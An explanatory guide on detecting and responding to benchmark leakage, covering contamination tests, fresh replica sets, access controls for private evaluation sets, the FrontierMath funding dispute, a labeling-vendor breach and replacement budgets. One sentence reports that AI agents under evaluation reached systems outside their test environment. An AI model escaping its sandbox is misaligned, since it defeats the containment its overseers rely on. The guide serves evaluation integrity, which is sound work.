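Fine-tuning on the benchmark questions raised scores by 8.8 points on average. Wang and colleagues still count 7.1 points of inflation after clean reinforcement learning, but they compare against a model that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with the clean model that had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the inflation is 5.0 points. So much of the false gain remained, while the evidence for it weakened. At a 5% false alarm rate, a fall in AUROC from 89% to 75% would reduce the share of seen items detected from about 54% to 24%.

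Detection was harder still in models that already reasoned well before the exposure. Most of the ten methods did little better than guessing on these models, even though one model's average score had risen from 48% to 60%. Training on some of the questions had also made the models more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, which left little difference between the two for a detector to measure.

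A company that trains its own model can avoid part of the problem by testing the checkpoint from the end of each training stage. An outside auditor, who usually has only the finished model, should give little weight to a likelihood test that finds no sign of leakage.

A leak can also occur during reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' short runs, adding the benchmark questions only at that stage made little difference to scores. Qwen scored 39.7% with the questions and 40.5% without them, while Llama scored 37.6% with them and 35.4% without. Longer training might have more effect. Likelihood tests aren't suited to this kind of leak, because reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers and doesn't train it to reproduce a given text.

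Tao and colleagues designed their Self-Critique test for such cases. It relies on the rigidity described earlier: asked for a different solution, a model tends to keep to its first line of reasoning on problems it has trained on. To measure this, the test computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token and high when many are plausible. The test compares the entropy sequences of the first and second solutions, and reduces the similarity score if their lengths differ. High similarity counts as a sign of exposure.

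Self-Critique's AUROC, averaged over two years of AIME and two kinds of logic puzzle, was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Three likelihood methods averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Self-Critique also works with limited access. On AIME 2025, using only the three most likely tokens at each step lowered its AUROC from about 0.72 to 0.70.

These results are modest and come from small samples. Each year of AIME has 30 problems. With 15 seen and 15 unseen, an AUROC of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90. An AUROC of 0.70 is too low to determine reliably whether the model has trained on one particular question. The study also doesn't cover open-ended medical advice, where a model's answers may agree because they are correct. For example, repeated answers should reach the same conclusion about whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin.

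### Searching what the model trained on

A developer with access to the training data can search it directly for the held-out items. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares each of its main benchmarks with the training text of the run that the benchmark evaluates. The search covers prompts and rubrics and, for the training run on tool use, the databases, documents and files that came with each task. The filter for Nemotron 3.5 was narrower, comparing only problem statements.

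For SWE-bench Verified, no item shared a run of 13 words with the training text, and no item had more than 6.6% of its eight-word runs in that text. No programming task in the training data came from the same code repository as a task in the three SWE benchmarks. This is a sensible precaution because OpenAI's audit suggests that models can learn the fixes from a project's own code. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the search also covered the benchmark's canary string, which appeared in no training prompt.

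The search has the usual limits of word matching. It also covers only the text from this round of training, and the model started from Nemotron 3.5 Super, which had already been trained on far more. Finding no matches is therefore evidence only about this round, and the model could have seen the set earlier.

### Fresh replicas

None of these tests shows how many points the leak added to the score. To find that out, as with a grader, the company has to compare the model's scores on the old questions with its scores on new ones. The new set should be made in the same way as the old one and kept private.

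GSM1k is the best-known example in language models. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI created it in 2024 by commissioning new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. They matched the two sets on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people solved the problems. Several model families did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while many of the strongest models of the time showed little difference.

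Suppose the company asks its current policy model the 200 old questions and 200 new ones. Physicians label all 400 answers in random order, without knowing which set each comes from. They accept 72 of the answers to the old questions (36%) and 52 of the answers to the new ones (26%).

1. Pool the results. If the two sets were equally easy for the model, the best estimate of its acceptance rate would be 124/400, or 31%.
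2. Compute the standard error of the gap under that assumption: √(0.31 × 0.69 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.046.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error: 0.10 / 0.046 = 2.2. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time.
4. Compute the 95% interval for the gap, which runs from about 1 to 19 points.

The company can conclude that the model does better on the old questions, but it has little idea how much better. The test can also easily miss a real gap. If the true gap were ten points, two sets of 200 questions would produce a significant result only about 58% of the time.

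### Matching difficulty

The calculation accounts for chance but not for a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Physicians who have already written 200 questions may have used up the common problems and turn to rarer ones. Even a careful copy of the procedure can produce a set that differs in difficulty. For example, the fall in accuracy on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test may reflect harder images rather than overuse of the old set.

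The company can check for this with a control model that can't have seen either set, such as a version from before the old questions existed. Suppose physicians accept 30% of its answers to the old questions and 27% of its answers to the new ones. The new set then seems about three points harder, so exposure may explain the other seven of the ten points.

But this correction adds noise. If the two models tend to succeed on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5, the seven points have a standard error of about 4.6, and the result is no longer significant. The correction also assumes that harder questions affect both models equally. A much weaker control might fail nearly every question in both sets and show no difference between them.

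Random assignment is a better solution. The company commissions 400 questions at once, randomly draws 200 for the trusted set and keeps the other 200 in reserve, where no one can access them. The two halves then differ in difficulty only by chance, which the standard error already accounts for. The reserve is fairly cheap because physicians don't have to label it until the company needs the comparison.

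The company can also use the reserve for likelihood tests, which need no labels. An AUROC of 0.70 is poor for judging single items, but it corresponds to a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations between the average scores of seen and unseen items. With 200 items in each group, the standard error of that difference is 0.1 standard deviations, so a leak of the whole set would be easy to detect. But a small difference in style could also look like a leak, for example if the new questions were slightly longer or used rarer drug names, because a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations would reach the usual threshold for significance. Random assignment also removes this problem.

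### What a positive or negative result supports

Verbatim recall is the strongest evidence available to outsiders. If a model can complete a long, unusual question from a private set but can't complete comparable new ones, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The evidence is weaker if the text is a stock phrase, if the tester supplied part of it, or if the physicians borrowed the question from a public page, since the model may have seen the page but not the set.

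Failure to find recall is much less informative, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its set has leaked, and that a recall probe gets verbatim text from 30% of models that have trained on a set and 1% of those that haven't. After a positive result, the probability of a leak is

0.2 × 0.30 / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 88%

After a negative result, it is

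0.2 × 0.70 / (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 15%

The negative result lowers the probability that the model has seen the set from 20% to only 15%, because most models that had seen it would also have passed. The model may have trained on a paraphrase, or on a single copy that changed its answers without enabling it to recite the text.

High scores on Min-K%, CoDeC or Self-Critique are reasons to investigate. Before calling the set leaked, the company should look for a matching performance gap between old and reserve questions, or for the items themselves in the training data. Low scores on these tests are weak evidence against a leak, particularly if the model went through reinforcement learning after any exposure to the set.

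A positive recall result also doesn't show which other items leaked. If the model recites six questions, the copy it trained on probably contained the rest, so dropping only those six would leave leaked items in the set. The company should stop using the whole set to evaluate that model and any later model built on it.

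## Restricting access and replacing a leaked set

If a company's trusted set leaks, the company has to replace it and protect the replacement better. A set's safety depends mostly on who can see its prompts, responses and labels, both in storage and during a test.

### Who sees what

The table compares five arrangements for testing a grader.

| Arrangement | Sees prompts and responses | Sees labels | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
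|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the company keeps the set and runs the tests | That team | That team | Developers can't read the grader's errors and rewrite its instructions to fit them | The files stay on company systems, where a training team may find them |
| An outside custodian keeps the set and runs the tests | The custodian | The custodian | The company's training teams have no files to collect | A breach at the custodian, or reuse of the items for another client |
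| A server runs an uploaded grader and returns only scores | The server's operator | The server's operator | Developers see no items at all | Fitting the grader to repeated scores |
| A server sends items to a grader on its owner's machines and returns only scores | The operator and the grader's owner | The server's operator | The labels stay hidden | The owner may store the prompts and responses |
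| The company and the custodian compute the score jointly from encrypted labels | Both | The custodian | The company gets no labels, and the custodian gets no individual verdicts | Prompts and responses, and repeated scores |

Hiding the labels doesn't protect the prompts if the server has to send them to a model available only through its owner's API.

Joint computation relies on a kind of encryption that lets people add numbers without decrypting them.

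1. The custodian encrypts the 200 labels, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, and sends them to the company.
2. The company runs its grader. Where the grader accepts an answer, the company takes the encrypted label as it is. Where the grader rejects one, the company computes the encrypted value of 1 minus the label. Either way, the result is an encrypted 1 if the grader agrees with the physician and an encrypted 0 if it doesn't.
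3. The company adds up the 200 encrypted results and returns only the sum.
4. The custodian decrypts the sum, say 156, and announces 78% agreement.

The company still needs the prompts and responses to run the grader. Hiding them too would require running the whole grader on encrypted text, which is very slow for a large language model. A more practical option is a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and can prove which program it is running. The company loads the grader, the custodian loads the set, and only the score leaves the processor. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program.

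Exact totals also reveal labels. A developer who changes one verdict per submission and watches the total can work out all 200 labels in about 200 submissions, so this arrangement needs a query budget too.

Whoever keeps the set should store it where AI agents under test can't reach it, because METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that such agents had reached systems outside their test environment.

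### Prompts that reach the tested model's owner

Scale AI, which sells training data and also ranks language models, limits which models its leaderboards accept because a developer could log the private prompts sent to its models. According to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model is by default eligible only the first time that any of its developer's models receives the prompts. For a major launch, Scale AI may make an exception if it considers the risk of overfitting low, but it then grays out the model on the leaderboard and notes the risk.

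The rule doesn't depend on a provider's promise to delete anything. But each prompt set gives only one clean result per developer, so it can't show whether that developer's next model is better. If a company that rents its grader followed the same rule, it would need a new trusted set for every new model from the provider. Scale AI planned to refresh its leaderboards several times a year.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, accepts some exposure and tries to limit it. Its testing policy, published by ARC Prize, divides the puzzles into three tiers:

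- Anyone can use the public tasks.
- The semi-private tasks go to commercial models during testing. ARC Prize requires the providers to agree to retain no data, but it acknowledges that these tasks may leak to a limited extent over time.
- The private tasks are open only to a few trusted parties, and ARC Prize uses them for the final ranking in its competition.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of the benchmark has 120 semi-private tasks. During the 2025 competition, scores on these tasks determined the public standings, while scores on the private tasks decided the winners. Kaggle's public and private leaderboards work the same way.

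ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. It expects some overfitting to the public tasks, so a narrowing gap between the two scores may mean the semi-private tasks are becoming exposed too. But the gap also narrows when models solve nearly everything in both sets, so the comparison is least useful for the strongest models.

Differences in difficulty also complicate the comparison. ARC Prize reports in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that a program that won an earlier competition scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones. Its author could have fitted it to the public tasks, which were already online, but ARC Prize says the semi-private tasks were also harder. Another system scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the first program's whole 22-point gap.

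ARC Prize now allows for such differences when it verifies outside submissions. It accepts a gap of up to 10 points on the first version of the benchmark, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. The three-point limit is strict for a set of 120 tasks. If a system can solve half of all such tasks, its score on a random 120 has a standard error of 4.6 points. Even if its public score were exactly 50%, the gap would exceed the limit by chance about half the time, unless ARC Prize had matched the two sets closely.

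A strict access rule can also leave a model without a score. Anthropic required every user of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, and that some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts. Scale AI's grayed-out entries are a compromise for such cases, because they give readers a result along with a reason to doubt it.

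### FrontierMath and its funder

The best-documented dispute about access concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research organization Epoch AI. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, many people assumed no AI developer could see the problems. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25%, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath.

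The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* criticized Epoch for not telling contributors about the funding, since some might have refused to take part. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, replied that the contract had prevented disclosure until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the set, but said the company had verbally agreed not to train on it.

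Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except that Epoch was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the statements.

The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a fair test needs problems nobody at OpenAI had seen, but OpenAI would still see the statements of these 50 problems. A developer that has a problem's statement can hire a mathematician to solve it.

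The second objection was that a promise not to train leaves other uses open. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* gives the example of checking a process reward model, a grader that scores each step of a solution. OpenAI could choose the grader that did best on FrontierMath, then train a model with it, without putting any FrontierMath problems in the training data. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders can't check this. One contributor to the benchmark pointed out that a written promise would be equally hard to verify. A written promise would at least make a breach riskier for OpenAI, and it could list the forbidden uses, including choosing checkpoints and testing graders.

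The holdout gives some independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the 53 whose solutions were held out. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 25 percentage points, so a large advantage is still possible. The comparison measures only the effect of having the solutions, because OpenAI has the problem statements for both groups.

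OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. However, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch ran one test of this tier by hand on the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's servers must have received the 20 withheld problems. There is no sign that OpenAI used them, but the security of a holdout tested this way depends on how OpenAI handles its logs as well as on Epoch's secrecy.

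### Labeling vendors

The vendor that supplies the experts usually has a copy of the set before anyone else. Mercor hires experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026, it disclosed a breach. Attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI models.

How much the attackers took is unclear. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* cites a Fortune report that they may have accessed clients' datasets. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, a claim Mercor had not confirmed. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that a sample seen by TechCrunch included references to Slack data and videos of workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. Meta paused its work with Mercor.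 None of these reports identifies a stolen test set, but a client that had stored a test set with Mercor would have to assume it might be exposed.

Clients might overlook two leakage routes alleged in the lawsuits that followed. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that plaintiffs claim the exposed material included screenshots of workers' computers. If so, keeping a trusted set inside the client's own labeling tool isn't enough, because a screenshot can capture the question, the answer and the physician's verdict together. Plaintiffs also claim that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims in the lawsuits and calls them speculative.

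A company can reduce the damage from such a breach by giving each vendor only part of the set, banning screen capture during labeling and requiring each vendor to delete its copies after delivery. The company should also record what each vendor held and when, because it will need those dates if a vendor reports a breach.

### What secrecy costs

FrontierMath shows how long label errors can last in a private set. At launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

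The early and late figures may not count the same kinds of error, but the difference is too large to ignore. A quick second review evidently missed most of the faults, and for 19 months mainly people with access could have found them. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to invite another group to look.

Outsiders helped check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are public, much sooner. After *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* challenged its answers, Scale AI, one of the test's creators, ran another review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts in that review disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

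A company that keeps its set private can still get some outside review by paying other physicians to recheck a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. These physicians should work through each case before seeing the recorded verdict, since a reviewer who only reads the verdict may find it plausible even if it is wrong.

Custody also makes the company dependent on the custodian, which can change its prices, close or get new owners. In June 2025, for example, Meta, which develops language models, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI. The contract should therefore let the company withdraw the set, see the access log and name an auditor. It should also require the custodian to disclose its funders, so that experts know who will use their work before they agree to write or label anything.

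### Responding to a leak

Suppose the company finds on 20 June that an employee copied 120 of the 200 medical answers, with their labels, into a training data folder, and file records date the copying to 3 March. The company should first block access to the folder and save the access logs. It should then remove the copy from the training data, keeping one secured copy for later searches.

The company next has to find out which systems the leak could have affected. The relevant date for each system is when developers collected its training data or last changed its instructions, since a training run that finished in April may have used data from February. The company also has to trace the earlier models each system derives from.

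| System | Relevant date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 4 | Finished 10 February | Not exposed, so its earlier score stands |
| Policy model 7 | Data collected 1 March, trained with Grader 4 until April | Not exposed |
| Grader 5 | Data collected 12 March, including the folder | Exposed |
| Grader 6 | Built from Grader 5 in May | Exposed through Grader 5 |
| Grader 7 | Built from Grader 4 with data collected 25 June, after the cleanup | Not exposed |

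If the company can't date the leak, it should treat the set as leaked from the last date it has evidence the set was secure. This means withdrawing more scores, but starting from the date of discovery would leave Grader 5 and Grader 6 on the list of clean systems. The company should also recalculate any pass rate it corrected using an exposed grader's sensitivity and specificity.

The company can then rescore Grader 5 on the 80 answers that weren't copied, provided none shares a question or patient with the 120 that were. The 80 may be harder or easier than the full set, though, because people rarely copy items at random. For example, the employee may have chosen clear answers for training new annotators. The table shows why this matters.

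| | Agreement on the 120 copied answers | Agreement on the other 80 | Agreement on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 4, not exposed | 103 (86%) | 57 (71%) | 160 (80%) |
| Grader 5, exposed | 114 (95%) | 59 (74%) | 173 (86.5%) |

Grader 5's agreement falls from 86.5% to 74% when the company drops the copied answers. Grader 4 also does much worse on the remaining 80 answers, so the leak doesn't explain the whole fall. Grader 5 beats Grader 4 by two answers on those 80, or 2.5 points. If its real improvement is the same on the copied answers, its agreement on the full set would be about 82.5%, which is Grader 4's 80% plus 2.5 points. The leak therefore added about four points.

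That estimate is rough. If the two graders differ in correctness on eight of the 80 answers, the 2.5-point improvement has a standard error of 3.5 points, so Grader 5 may be no better than Grader 4.

In FrontierMath's hardest tier, the problems withheld from OpenAI seem to be easier than the ones it could see. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch withheld (50%). If the two groups were equally hard, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, and exposure should have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro later showed the same pattern (25% and 55%), but this adds little evidence because the two models probably solved many of the same problems.

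The withheld problems may be easier. Faulty reference answers could also be responsible, because a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the reference answer is wrong. Epoch later corrected or removed 19 of the tier's 50 problems, including two public ones. The GPT-5.2 result gives no evidence of overfitting, as Epoch says, but if the withheld problems are easier, a moderate advantage on the other 28 could go unnoticed.

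Anyone who relied on an exposed score needs to know about the leak. Scale AI's gray entries keep a doubtful result visible with a warning, while ARC Prize reserves the right to remove a result and publicly declare it invalid. A warning is appropriate when exposure is possible but unproven. The company should withdraw Grader 5's score, because the grader's training data included the labels, and publish the new estimate with its margin of error. It can move the 120 leaked answers to the tuning split.

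### What a replacement costs

The budget below covers 200 new medical items, each labeled by two physicians. Every price and time is an assumption, including the physician rate of $150 an hour. The budget starts with 240 questions because some will turn out to be ambiguous or too similar to others.

| Work | Assumed time | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 240 questions | 20 minutes each | 80 | $12,000 |
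| Label 240 answers twice | 15 minutes per label | 120 | $18,000 |
| Settle disagreements on 48 answers | 20 minutes each | 16 | $2,400 |
| Relabel 50 old answers twice | 15 minutes per label | 25 | $3,750 |
| Train six physicians | 3 hours each | 18 | $2,700 |
| Coordinate the work and search for duplicates | $80 an hour | 60 | $4,800 |
| Total | | 319 | $43,650 |

This comes to about $218 for each item the company keeps. If physicians cost $300 an hour, the total rises to $82,500. Items in harder subjects can cost more. A commenter on the FrontierMath post estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that each problem paid $300 to $1,000 and that the whole project cost $400,000 to $2 million.

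Assuming that five out of six questions will be kept may also be optimistic. OpenAI reviewed about 3.4 candidates for every task it kept in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, 200 items would require 680 candidates, which would cost $85,000 to write and label. But OpenAI was filtering existing material, and physicians writing to a specification should have a smaller share of their questions rejected.

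Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. Six physicians who each work five hours a week need almost nine weeks to complete the 259 hours of medical work. The company could skip writing new questions and start labeling at once if it had the reserve of unlabeled questions described earlier and hadn't stored it in the place that leaked.

### When to replace a set

Waiting for proof of a leak is risky because most tests for exposure miss many leaks. If, for illustration, a set has a 15% chance each year of leaking unnoticed, the chance that it has leaked is 28% after two years and 39% after three. A set that never leaves the company's machines should last longer than one that passes through several providers. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, partly to move testing to less exposed tasks.

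The company could instead replace 50 of the 200 items every quarter. No item would then stay in use for more than a year, and consecutive versions would share 150 items, which makes their scores easier to compare. But an unnoticed leak would also affect the next few versions. After a known leak of the whole file, the company has to replace all 200 items at once.

Each version of the set needs its own number and a list of changes. Epoch keeps the old version of FrontierMath's hardest tier online next to the corrected one, so readers can tell which problems a score refers to. Changing the format while replacing the set would make old and new scores much harder to compare, as happened with RewardBench 2.

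### Linking old and new scores

Suppose Grader 4 matched the physicians' labels on 80% of the old set, and a later version, Grader 8, matches the new physicians' labels on 164 of the 200 new answers (82%). Grader 8 isn't necessarily two points better, because the new answers may be harder to grade or the new physicians stricter.

The best way to link the two sets is to run Grader 4 on the new one as well. If it gets 152 of the 200 answers right (76%), Grader 8 is six points better on the same answers. If exactly one of the graders is right on 24 answers, the standard error of this improvement is 2.4 points, so it is probably real. Converting Grader 8's score to the old scale is less precise. The new set seems four points harder for Grader 4, which would turn Grader 8's 82% into 86%, but that four-point difference has a standard error of about four points.

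If the old grader no longer runs, for instance because the provider has retired its model, the company can link the old and new sets through answers that appear in both. It keeps 50 old answers that never leaked, has the new physicians relabel them among the 200 new ones, and runs Grader 8 on all 250. It already has Grader 4's verdicts on the 50. Suppose Grader 4 agrees with the new labels on 40 of them and Grader 8 on 43. Grader 8 again appears six points better, but if only one of the two graders matches the new label on nine of the 50, the standard error of the difference is also six points. With 100 overlapping answers and the same proportions, it would be about four.

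The overlap also helps separate changes in the answers from changes in the physicians. If the new physicians reverse many of the old verdicts, their standards probably differ from those of the original physicians. If they confirm nearly all of them, and Grader 8 still does better on the old answers than on the new ones, the new answers are probably harder. With these numbers, Grader 8 agrees with the physicians on 86% of the old answers and 82% of the new ones, but the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

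The overlapping answers must not have leaked. If Grader 8 had trained on them and got 48 of the 50 right, the new set would seem 14 points harder instead of four. A company that adjusted for this apparent difference in difficulty would raise Grader 8's score from 82% to 96%, so the old leak would inflate the new results too.
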